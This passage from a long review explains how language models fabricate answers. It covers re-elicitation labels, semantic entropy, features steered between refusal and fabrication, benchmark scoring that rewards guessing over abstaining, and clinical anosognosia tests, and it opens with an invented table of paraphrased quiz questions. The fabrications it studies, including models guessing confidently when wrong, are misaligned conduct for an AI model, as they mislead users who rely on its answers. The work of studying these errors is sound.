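| Name the famous band whose first gig was at the Boardwalk club. | The Stone Roses |
| Which famous band first performed live at the Boardwalk club? | The Smiths |
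| At the Boardwalk club, which famous band played its first show? | The Stone Roses |
| Which famous band's first gig took place at the Boardwalk club? | Oasis |
| What is the famous band that first played live at the Boardwalk club? | The Stone Roses |
| What famous band had its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | Joy Division |
| Whose first gig, among famous bands, was at the Boardwalk club? | I don't know |

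The error is a semantic illusion, because one paraphrase produced "Oasis". If that reply had been "Joy Division", the label would be expressed uncertainty, because the reply in the last row is "I don't know". If the last reply had also named a wrong band, the label would be confabulation, even though the wrong answers differ from each other. A paraphrase that mentioned Manchester or the Gallagher brothers would break the rules, because it would give the model a hint.

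Under these definitions, if the model had answered "I don't know" to the original question and "Oasis" to one paraphrase, the label would still be semantic illusion, and the question would count as a hallucination. This conflicts with the scheme's principle that a hallucination is a *confident* error. Anyone who uses the labels should probably exclude such cases.

The term "semantic illusion" also has an older meaning, the failure to notice a false presupposition. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested ChatGPT with such questions, including one that described Snoopy as a cat. Kim and colleagues use the term for any error that re-elicitation corrects, even if the question contains nothing false.

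### How stable the labels are

Kim and colleagues applied the test to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from two public collections. They combined 30 paraphrases of each question with three instructions and five ways of picking tokens, for 450 conditions. Labels based on only ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8), so they recommend ten as the default. The labels were also more stable than the wording of the answers. At a fairly high temperature, Llama gave exactly the same text only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

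Results from ten paraphrases agree with results from all 30 partly because the ten are drawn from the 30. Ten can also be too few to test a single question. On the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly for only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama for 13%, or about five and four out of 30. A random ten would miss all five about 11% of the time and all four about 18% of the time. These misses have little effect on an overall rate but matter a good deal when classifying a single fabrication.

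The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single right answer is enough for the label and a model may guess it. A model that picked at random among four plausible bands would have a 94% chance of naming Oasis at least once in ten attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable on average. This is good evidence that the paraphrases contained no hints, but it does not rule out lucky guesses.

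Other researchers used stricter tests. Simhi and colleagues credited a model with knowledge only if it answered correctly on all six attempts, and Calderon and colleagues required correct answers on a majority of eight. An easy safeguard would be to report how often the right answer appeared compared with the most common wrong ones. In the invented example, "Oasis" appeared once and "Joy Division" twice, which is weak evidence that the model knew the answer.

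The instructions had a much larger effect than the number of paraphrases. When all the instructions just asked for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues then added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of confabulations fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The model would therefore have abstained on most of the questions counted as confabulations if it had been told it could. A confabulation rate means little unless the researchers state whether they told the model it could abstain.

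### Which methods help with which error

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels.

Seven of the methods estimate the model's uncertainty. On average, they corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge were the only group to correct confabulations at a meaningful rate, about 20%. Even they corrected semantic illusions more often, perhaps because they did not always supply the knowledge the model lacked.

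The detection results were more mixed. When the labels came from answer-only instructions, the seven uncertainty methods missed, on average, about a third of both types of error. When the labels also took account of the "I don't know" instruction, the methods missed half of the few remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. The methods varied widely, so these averages are rough.

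The detectors were best at flagging expressed uncertainty, which is not hallucination under this definition. A detector could therefore seem effective mainly by flagging replies that already express uncertainty.

Performance also depended on the type of signal a method used. Methods that rely on the doubt a model expresses in words were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods that compare the meanings of several answers did best at correcting semantic illusions. Methods that use the model's hidden states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions.

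A sceptic could say that the result was guaranteed, since a confabulation is defined as an error that persists after rewording. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that involve no rewording, including those that act on the model's internal states. This is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of error. Questions that a model gets wrong under every condition may just be harder, and most methods do worse on harder questions.

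Every group of methods corrected semantic illusions more easily, so the correction results do not show a double dissociation by the standard researchers apply to patients. The detection results come closer, since verbal signals do worst on confabulations, while hidden states do better on confabulations than on semantic illusions. However, Kim and colleagues had only two methods with verbal signals and four that read hidden states, with one method in both groups.

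### Why the confabulation rate is an upper bound

Testing under more conditions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because later tests can't undo a right answer the model has already given. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. Strictly, the bound should also include questions labelled expressed uncertainty, since the model never answered those correctly either. Together, the two labels make up 38% of errors without the "I don't know" instruction and 36% with it, so their total changes much less than the confabulation rate alone.

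Other experiments suggest that the true figure could be well below the bound. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models. They also trained a linear probe to judge whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list themselves, the probe scored it above every wrong answer. Re-elicitation might well label such questions confabulations, although the model holds information that singles out the right answer. (The researchers used only one wording per question, so a paraphrase might have helped.)

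Calderon and colleagues tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they showed each model the passage that comes just before the fact in the original article and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly.

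When models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find a fact it already has. Kim and colleagues did not switch reasoning on in their test, although doing so adds no outside information. If they had, some of the confabulations would probably have been classified as semantic illusions.

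Re-elicitation would not allow the passage from the article, because the passage gives the model extra context. It works more like the first two sounds of a word in the naming test. Calderon and colleagues also used a counterpart to the pointing task, in which the model chose the right answer from a list. Models answered less accurately when a question reversed the order of a fact in the original text, such as asking for the band when the article named the band first and the club second. But they picked the right answer from a list at least about as well for reversed questions as for direct ones. In patients, this pattern would suggest a problem of access.

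One of their findings seems to count against re-elicitation. Across 104 statistical comparisons, closely copied and naturally reworded questions produced no significant difference in performance. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, because a new wording can correct some answers and spoil others while the average stays the same. But it also fits the explanation that a paraphrase mostly gives the model another random attempt. Repeating the original question as many times as there are paraphrases, with the same settings, would show how much the rewording itself contributes.

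### Semantic entropy

Two years before the re-elicitation test, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave "confabulation" a different meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a *Nature* paper co-written by Yarin Gal, who also worked on the later test. They defined confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

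To detect such errors, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to the same question and grouped them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Ordinary entropy would treat them as different. The simplest version of semantic entropy uses only the share of answers in each group:

SE = −Σ (*n*₍c₎/*M*) ln(*n*₍c₎/*M*)

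Here *M* is the number of samples and *n*₍c₎ is the number in group *c*. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats rather than bits. If ten answers about the Boardwalk club split into five for the Stone Roses, three for Joy Division and two for the Smiths, then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 ≈ 1.03 nats.

Ten identical answers have an entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether they are right or wrong. Ten answers with ten different meanings have the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30.

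The method worked fairly well as a general detector of errors. When one right answer and one wrong answer from a model were compared, semantic entropy ranked the right one as more certain 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Ordinary entropy did so 69% of the time, and random guessing would do so 50% of the time. However, the grouping can go wrong. In one case, it separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, so a model that was right every time looked uncertain.

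Semantic entropy cannot detect consistent errors, and Farquhar and colleagues did not design it to. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024). *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on errors for which 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. On these errors, the score that had averaged 0.79 was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than chance and sometimes worse. On errors that varied between samples, it was between 0.82 and 0.92. In two families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer varying errors than the smaller ones but about as many consistent errors.

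### Two meanings of "confabulation"

The two definitions only partly overlap. The table's first column describes repeated answers to the original question, and the second describes what happens when an examiner rewords that question. In the second row, the answer the examiner set out to classify was one of the wrong ones.

| Original question | Reworded questions | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
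|---|---|---|---|
| Varying wrong answers | Always wrong, no doubt | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Some wrong, some right | Any result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Varying wrong answers | Sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Varying wrong answers | Never right, some doubt | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
| Same wrong answer | Sometimes right | Consistent error | Semantic illusion |
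| Same wrong answer | Always wrong, no doubt | Consistent error | Confabulation |

Both definitions include only the errors in the first row. The entropy alone does not determine which row an error belongs to. If the two answers naming the Smiths had named Oasis instead, the entropy would still be 1.03 nats, but the error would move from the first row to the second.

The definitions also come with opposite explanations. Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge. But if a model sometimes gives the right answer about sotorasib, the knowledge is accessible by the re-elicitation test. The two explanations are partly compatible if knowledge comes in degrees, since a model that had learned a fact weakly would give the right answer only occasionally.

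Researchers still use the word "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, uses it for arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do. A reader who sees that a method "detects confabulations" has to check the definition, because a method that works on one kind may fail completely on the other.

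### Spontaneous or provoked?

Neither definition separates spontaneous from provoked fabrications. Every error in the experiments by Kim and colleagues was an answer to a direct question, so by the trigger criterion the semantic illusions and the confabulations were all provoked.

The labels might still match the clinical forms by cause. Kim and colleagues chose the name "confabulation" because they associate the clinical condition with missing memories. That association fits one explanation of provoked confabulation that Belli and colleagues describe, in which a patient tries to recall something from a deficient memory. But it fits spontaneous confabulation poorly. The woman with the suitcase, for example, acted on a stored memory that no longer applied, so in this respect her error is closer to a semantic illusion.

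Arbitrary variation is not part of the clinical definition either. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes patients who feel certain they are right and strongly resist correction. A patient who gave the same false account every time would still be confabulating, but a model that did so would not meet Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Kim and colleagues' definition allows for such persistence, though their test never contradicts the model. Telling a model it is wrong, as people told the woman with the suitcase, would add information, so it would no longer be re-elicitation.

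Re-elicitation could still help classify unrequested fabrications if researchers first turned them into questions. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

The same procedure would work for the model that volunteered that George Eliot finished *Middlemarch* in Florence. An examiner could ask it where Eliot finished the novel, in ten wordings. If the model usually answered correctly, it would have fabricated the detail spontaneously but not when questioned. If one model produced many such cases and another produced many of the reverse, that would be the closest equivalent so far to the contrast between the woman with the suitcase and the woman with 37 intrusions.

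## What happens inside a model when it fabricates

The argument that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders rests partly on evidence that they have different causes, since patients who act on their false memories tend to fail tests of reality filtering. If a language model's spontaneous and provoked fabrications also had different causes, the difference might appear in its hidden states. Researchers can examine these more closely than neurologists can examine a brain, because they can record every number in a hidden state, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. So far they have mostly used this access to study why a model invents an answer to one question but declines to answer another.

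### Features and steering

A single number in a hidden state rarely means much, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of the numbers that rise and fall with some property of the text. They can find these by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary of directions. One such autoencoder has 32,768 features and uses 50 of them to rebuild each hidden state of 2,048 numbers. The features start without labels, so researchers work out what each one represents from the text that activates it.

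A feature that is active whenever a model declines to answer could be a mere by-product. To find out, researchers add a multiple of its direction, *d*, to the hidden state, *h*, while the model is running:

*h*₍new₎ = *h* + α*d*

This is called steering. α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. If the answers change as expected, and random directions of the same length don't have the same effect, the direction probably influences behaviour. Very strong pushes can disrupt a model in any direction.

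### Familiar names

The best-known account of why models decline comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic. When Haiku simply continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The model's developers traced the second reply through its features and compared it with the reply to the same question about Michael Jordan. They found roughly this sequence:

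1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about the person, "known answer" features become active and suppress both of the other groups.
4. Meanwhile, the word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. They determine the reply only if the "can't answer" features are weak enough.

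Batkin's name does not trigger the third step, so the model declines. Jordan's does, and the model answers "Basketball".

On this account, a model fabricates when a name is familiar enough to trigger the third step but the model lacks the fact it needs. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name any. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson.

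The developers then suppressed these features in the Karpathy question, which eventually made the model decline to answer. Activating them in the Batson question made it fabricate an answer, and the same change in the Batkin question produced a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

These interventions are good evidence that the features matter, but the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the "unknown name" features also failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The traced sequence is probably only part of the mechanism.

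In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, some features responded almost exclusively to known names and others to unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

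Ferrando and colleagues then steered the smaller Gemma model on questions about unknown names. Steering it along the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time, and removing that direction from its weights made refusals much rarer. Steering it along the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

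Gemma may tend to answer unless an unfamiliar name triggers a refusal. This explanation fits these results at least as well as the one in later papers, which cite the results as evidence that Gemma declines by default. If familiar names worked by switching off a default refusal, the push along the "known" direction should have had a larger effect.

The "unknown" direction also interferes with recall. When a model answers a question about a person, some of its attention components copy facts from the name to the point where the answer begins. Steering along the "unknown" direction made these components attend less to the name, even when the name was known.

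A model can recognize a name and still answer incorrectly. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that steering also worked on Arabic prompts, although the model confidently associated the Eiffel Tower with Dubai. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for signs of a coming error, using only questions that the model had attempted. One feature was typically active on text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the feature's activity identified the wrong one about 73% of the time. The hidden state therefore evidently contained some information about the error even when the model went on to answer.

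Steering experiments can mislead when researchers count only refusals. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, steering a single feature did not improve the match between a model's refusals and its knowledge. Removing 200 features together had a clear effect, but checking the answers showed that the model was fabricating more. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

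### A model that answers by default

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined what can be learned from a model's hidden state before it produces the first token of its answer. Kazei mainly studied Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model from Alibaba, and asked it 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

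| Questions | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| All | 235 | 147 | 402 |

The model never declined an obscure question from before the cutoff, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. It seems to have declined in response to signs that a question was recent, rather than to a lack of knowledge in general.

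A probe that predicts refusals could do well merely by detecting dates, because nearly every question about events after the cutoff mentions a year. Kazei therefore also trained classifiers on only the features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and year. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best of these classifiers.

The probe's margin in predicting whether a model would refuse or fabricate was 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B. The Llama result is within the normal variation between test runs. Llama declined 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, so there were few fabrications to compare with its refusals. On two other question sets, a probe for Llama's refusals had margins of 18 and 25 points. Llama's small margin here may therefore be due to the choice of questions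 rather than a lack of information in its hidden states.

In Qwen, the probe was largely detecting the opening words of a refusal, a much narrower signal than awareness of ignorance. Nearly all of the model's refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and when Kazei calculated which tokens the probe's direction favoured, the top ten were all forms of "as".

Steering along this direction had the following effects on groups of 30 questions. Pushes towards refusal were about 0.9 times the average length of the hidden state, and pushes away from refusal were about 1.2 times that length.

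| Original answer | Push | Opened like a refusal | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | None | 10% | No refusals |
| Wrong | Towards refusal | 97% | 30% refusals |
| Refusal | Away from refusal | 0% | 77% wrong, 17% refusals |
| Correct | Towards refusal | 63% | 57% correct, 30% wrong |
| Correct | Away from refusal | 0% | 93% correct |

The push towards refusal changed almost every opening, but only about a third of the wrong answers became full refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to decline and then answered anyway. Doubling the push did not raise the proportion of full refusals. With only 30 questions, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

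Kazei got about the same proportion by forcing the model to begin with the words of a refusal, without changing its hidden state. This suggests that the direction works by selecting the first token, and that ordinary text prediction then produces the rest of the response. Pushing the hidden state the opposite way mostly turned refusals into fabrications. It almost never produced a correct answer, so the model had not been refusing questions it could otherwise have answered.

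Gemma was easier to steer. Pushing its hidden state by no more than the state's own length turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes in random directions. A far stronger push raised the share to 87%, but some of the effect at that strength may come from disrupting the model.

Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for any that marked Qwen's fabrications. Several features marked refusals, and the direction of one was enough to change the most likely first token to a refusal opening on all 30 wrong answers tested. No comparable feature marked fabrications, and the features most associated with them concerned topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that fabrication in this model is the ordinary process of answering with a fact missing. The search could have missed a feature, because it covered one dictionary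 at one layer and that dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states.

If this is right, Qwen3-1.7B has the opposite default from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It tries to answer unless something, apparently a recent date, triggers a refusal. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Haiku because the Llama model declines so often, and suspects that later training explains the difference. Llama 3's developers describe a training stage that taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently but incorrectly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

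Llama's hidden states also contained more information than Qwen's about whether an answer would be correct. On the question set PopQA, a probe for correctness had a margin of 24.9 points on Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 4.4 on Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 on Qwen3-4B. Most of Llama's margin remained when Kazei left out the refusals. So a probe could often distinguish Llama's upcoming errors from its correct answers, even though Qwen's fabrications had no identifiable mark. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model.

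### Token probability as a sign of error

An easier way to look for fabrications would be to check the probability the model assigned to each word it produced. In Kazei's experiment, the average log-probability per token was −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones, which here include refusals. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.86. The two groups overlapped heavily, and Kazei considers the measure too weak to predict errors.

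One reason is that most tokens in an answer are easy to predict. Suppose a model writes a sentence of ten tokens, nine of them with a probability of 0.99. The tenth begins a person's name and has a probability of only 0.40. The average log-probability is

(9 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.40) / 10 ≈ −0.10

This is the same as the average for correct answers, although the model gave the decisive token a probability below 50%. Looking only at the tokens that contain the answer would help, but not when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong name.

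Some fabrications are more probable than a typical correct answer. In an early trial, Qwen3-1.7B stated that Alexander Zverev had beaten Novak Djokovic in the final of the 2023 French Open, which Djokovic won. This false answer had an average log-probability of −0.087. The five most confident fabrications in the main experiment had typical token probabilities of about 0.95. Refusals also tend to have high probabilities because they use stock phrases.

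Token probabilities can be more informative in other settings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. An answer with a probability of 0.7 was right about 70% of the time. The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

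### A direction for invented entities

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) report a direction associated with fabrication, which seems at first to contradict Kazei. They gave Llama 3 8B questions about real and invented things in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and medical conditions. They recorded the hidden state just before the answer began and calculated a direction that separated the two groups of questions.

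The direction carried over well between most subjects. A classifier trained on questions about celebrities sorted questions about proteins with 99% accuracy, and classifiers trained on all categories but one sorted the remaining category with at least 92% accuracy. Training on medical questions alone worked badly, often no better than chance. Training on questions that required no knowledge of the thing named, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, also failed, so the direction reflects more than whether the name is familiar.

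Steering also changed the answers. When asked about "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist, the unmodified model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. Steering it towards the real entities made it say there was no such disorder, while steering it the other way made it invent different symptoms. Moderate steering left answers about real things largely intact, but extreme steering made the model fail on those as well. Ardoin and colleagues found similar directions in three other models, and a clearer one in Qwen2.5-14B than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

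The findings of Ardoin and colleagues and Kazei conflict less than they seem to, because Ardoin and colleagues compared questions about real and invented things, while Kazei compared fabrications with refusals. A direction that separates real from invented things need not separate fabrications from refusals, since a model may either fabricate or decline when asked about an invented name. Kazei was also looking for a single dictionary entry, whereas a direction calculated from labelled examples can combine many features. Ardoin and colleagues accept that theirs may be a mixture, for instance of an "unknown topic" feature and a "creative" one. Both studies were able to move a model between declining and fabricating.

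The results of Ardoin and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Ferrando and colleagues. In Gemma, pushing the model towards "known" made it more likely to invent an answer. In Llama 3 8B, pushing the model towards real entities made it more likely to decline. The results may differ because the directions were measured at different positions. Ferrando and colleagues found theirs at the end of the name, where the hidden state may mainly reflect whether the name is familiar. Ardoin and colleagues found theirs at the end of the whole question, where the hidden state may reflect the kind of answer the model is about to give. Applying both methods to one model would test this explanation.

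### Why training favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a two-part explanation for why models acquire a tendency to answer when they lack the fact. Each part covers one of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model can perform the second task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

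error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 20% of statements about birthdays and δ is zero, at least 39% of the statements it generates will be wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid errors, but it would predict the training text poorly, so δ would be large.

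Facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times. This part of the explanation fits facts that a model never properly learned better than facts that it has stored but fails to recall.

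Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Students who lose nothing for a wrong answer should always guess, and the same is true of a model. If the chance of being right is *p* and a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score for answering is

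*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Abstaining scores zero. Each column below gives the expected score for a different penalty.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty has to be *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 75% therefore needs a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2).

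The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. With a penalty of 1, it scores −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05. (Both would have done better by never answering.)

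When the prompt stated that there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its correct answers rose to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. A model's tendency to fabricate therefore depends on the stated penalty for errors as well as on what the model has learned.

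Kalai and colleagues also tested four much larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more when the prompt announced a higher reward for abstaining, but they still answered too often. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining every time.

The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that benchmarks cause models to fabricate is less certain. It assumes that developers select models and training methods largely by accuracy, which is plausible. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare their fabrications, but the 2026 experiments changed only the prompts and the scoring. Kazei's comparison of Llama and Qwen offers some indirect support, since the family whose developers trained it to decline refused more often.

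### Prompted and unprompted fabrications

No study has yet shown that prompted and unprompted fabrications have separate internal signatures. The experiments on hidden states all used direct questions or short prompts, so every fabrication in them counts as provoked under the trigger criterion. Ardoin and colleagues call the behaviour they study "spontaneous", but they mean that they did not induce it by putting words into the model's answer. They interpret their results as evidence that fabrication is mainly "a direct reaction to the prompt question". Many of their prompts presuppose that an invented thing exists, which is clear provocation.

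The mechanism that makes a model decline may have little effect on unrequested details. Kazei's steering worked by changing the first token of the answer, but an unrequested detail appears after the model has begun to answer. In the *Middlemarch* example, the book was familiar and the main answer was correct, so the model had no reason to decline before it added the false detail about Florence.

To test whether spontaneous and provoked fabrications have separate signatures, researchers could collect false details that a model added without being asked and false answers it gave to direct questions about similar facts. They would record the hidden state just before each false statement, and just before true statements in the same positions. If a probe trained to detect the spontaneous errors also detected the provoked ones, the two would share at least part of their signature. If a probe trained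 on either kind detected only that kind, that would be evidence for two kinds of fabrication, unless the probes were just detecting how far into the answer the statement came.

Such a study should also include larger models. Kazei tested no model above 4 billion parameters, and the largest Ardoin and colleagues used has 14 billion. The tests on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 measured only their answers. Outside researchers cannot examine the hidden states of these four models because the developers have not released the weights, but they could examine those of the largest open models.

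## How clinicians assess anosognosia and tell it from confabulation

The hidden states of some models in these experiments contained information about a coming error, but the models gave the wrong answer anyway. Neurologists face a similar puzzle when some people who have just had a stroke insist that they can move a paralyzed arm. This is why they developed many of their tests for anosognosia to assess people with hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body.

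### Interviews and confrontation

A common scale, which Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, grades patients by how much prompting they need before they acknowledge their paralysis. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) explains the four grades. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked, in general terms, what is troubling them, 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their limbs, 2 if they acknowledge it only after a routine examination has demonstrated it, and 3 if they never acknowledge it.

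The scale is quick and works at the bedside, but low scores are ambiguous. A patient in severe pain may mention the pain first and the arm only later, which looks like mild unawareness. The threshold also greatly affects how common the condition seems. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014) report in *Restoring awareness* that early studies found anosognosia in 33% to 55% of stroke patients, while researchers who required a score of at least 2 found it in only 10% to 18%.

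In a later interview by Berti and colleagues, the examiner also confronts patients who deny that their left arm is weak. The examiner asks them to touch the examiner's hand with that arm, and then asks whether they have done so. A patient who says yes without having touched the hand has not registered a failure that happened seconds earlier. Repeating the interview can make its results less reliable, because patients may learn which answers the staff expect without becoming more aware of their weakness.

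### Discrepancy scores and predictions

Other tests compare what patients think they can do with what someone else has observed. In the Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-m), the patient looks at drawings of eight tasks that need both hands and four that need both legs, and rates each on a four-point scale. A caregiver rates the patient on the same tasks. The score is the sum of the differences:

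*D* = Σ (*cᵢ* − *pᵢ*)

Here *cᵢ* is the caregiver's rating of task *i* and *pᵢ* is the patient's. Suppose that 0 means no difficulty and 3 means the greatest difficulty, and that a patient with a paralysed left side produces these invented totals:

| Tasks | Caregiver | Patient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight two-handed tasks | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| Four two-legged tasks | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| All twelve | 33 | 6 | 27 |

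The maximum score is 36, and anything above 24 counts as severe anosognosia, so this patient's 27 is severe. An equally paralysed patient whose own ratings totalled 31 would score 2 and be classed as aware.

The score depends on both the size of the deficit and the patient's awareness of it. If the caregiver's ratings added up to only 10, a patient who denied every difficulty would score 10 and count as mildly anosognosic. This may partly explain why patients who had more severe trouble using everyday tools overestimated themselves more in *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT*, which used the same kind of score.

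People who have lost much of their language can take the VATA-m because it uses drawings. It also includes one-handed and impossible actions to detect patients who answer at random. On this test, 40% of 33 patients with left-sided brain damage showed signs of anosognosia. Clinicians had associated the condition mainly with right-sided damage, perhaps because patients with left-sided damage often cannot manage a spoken interview.

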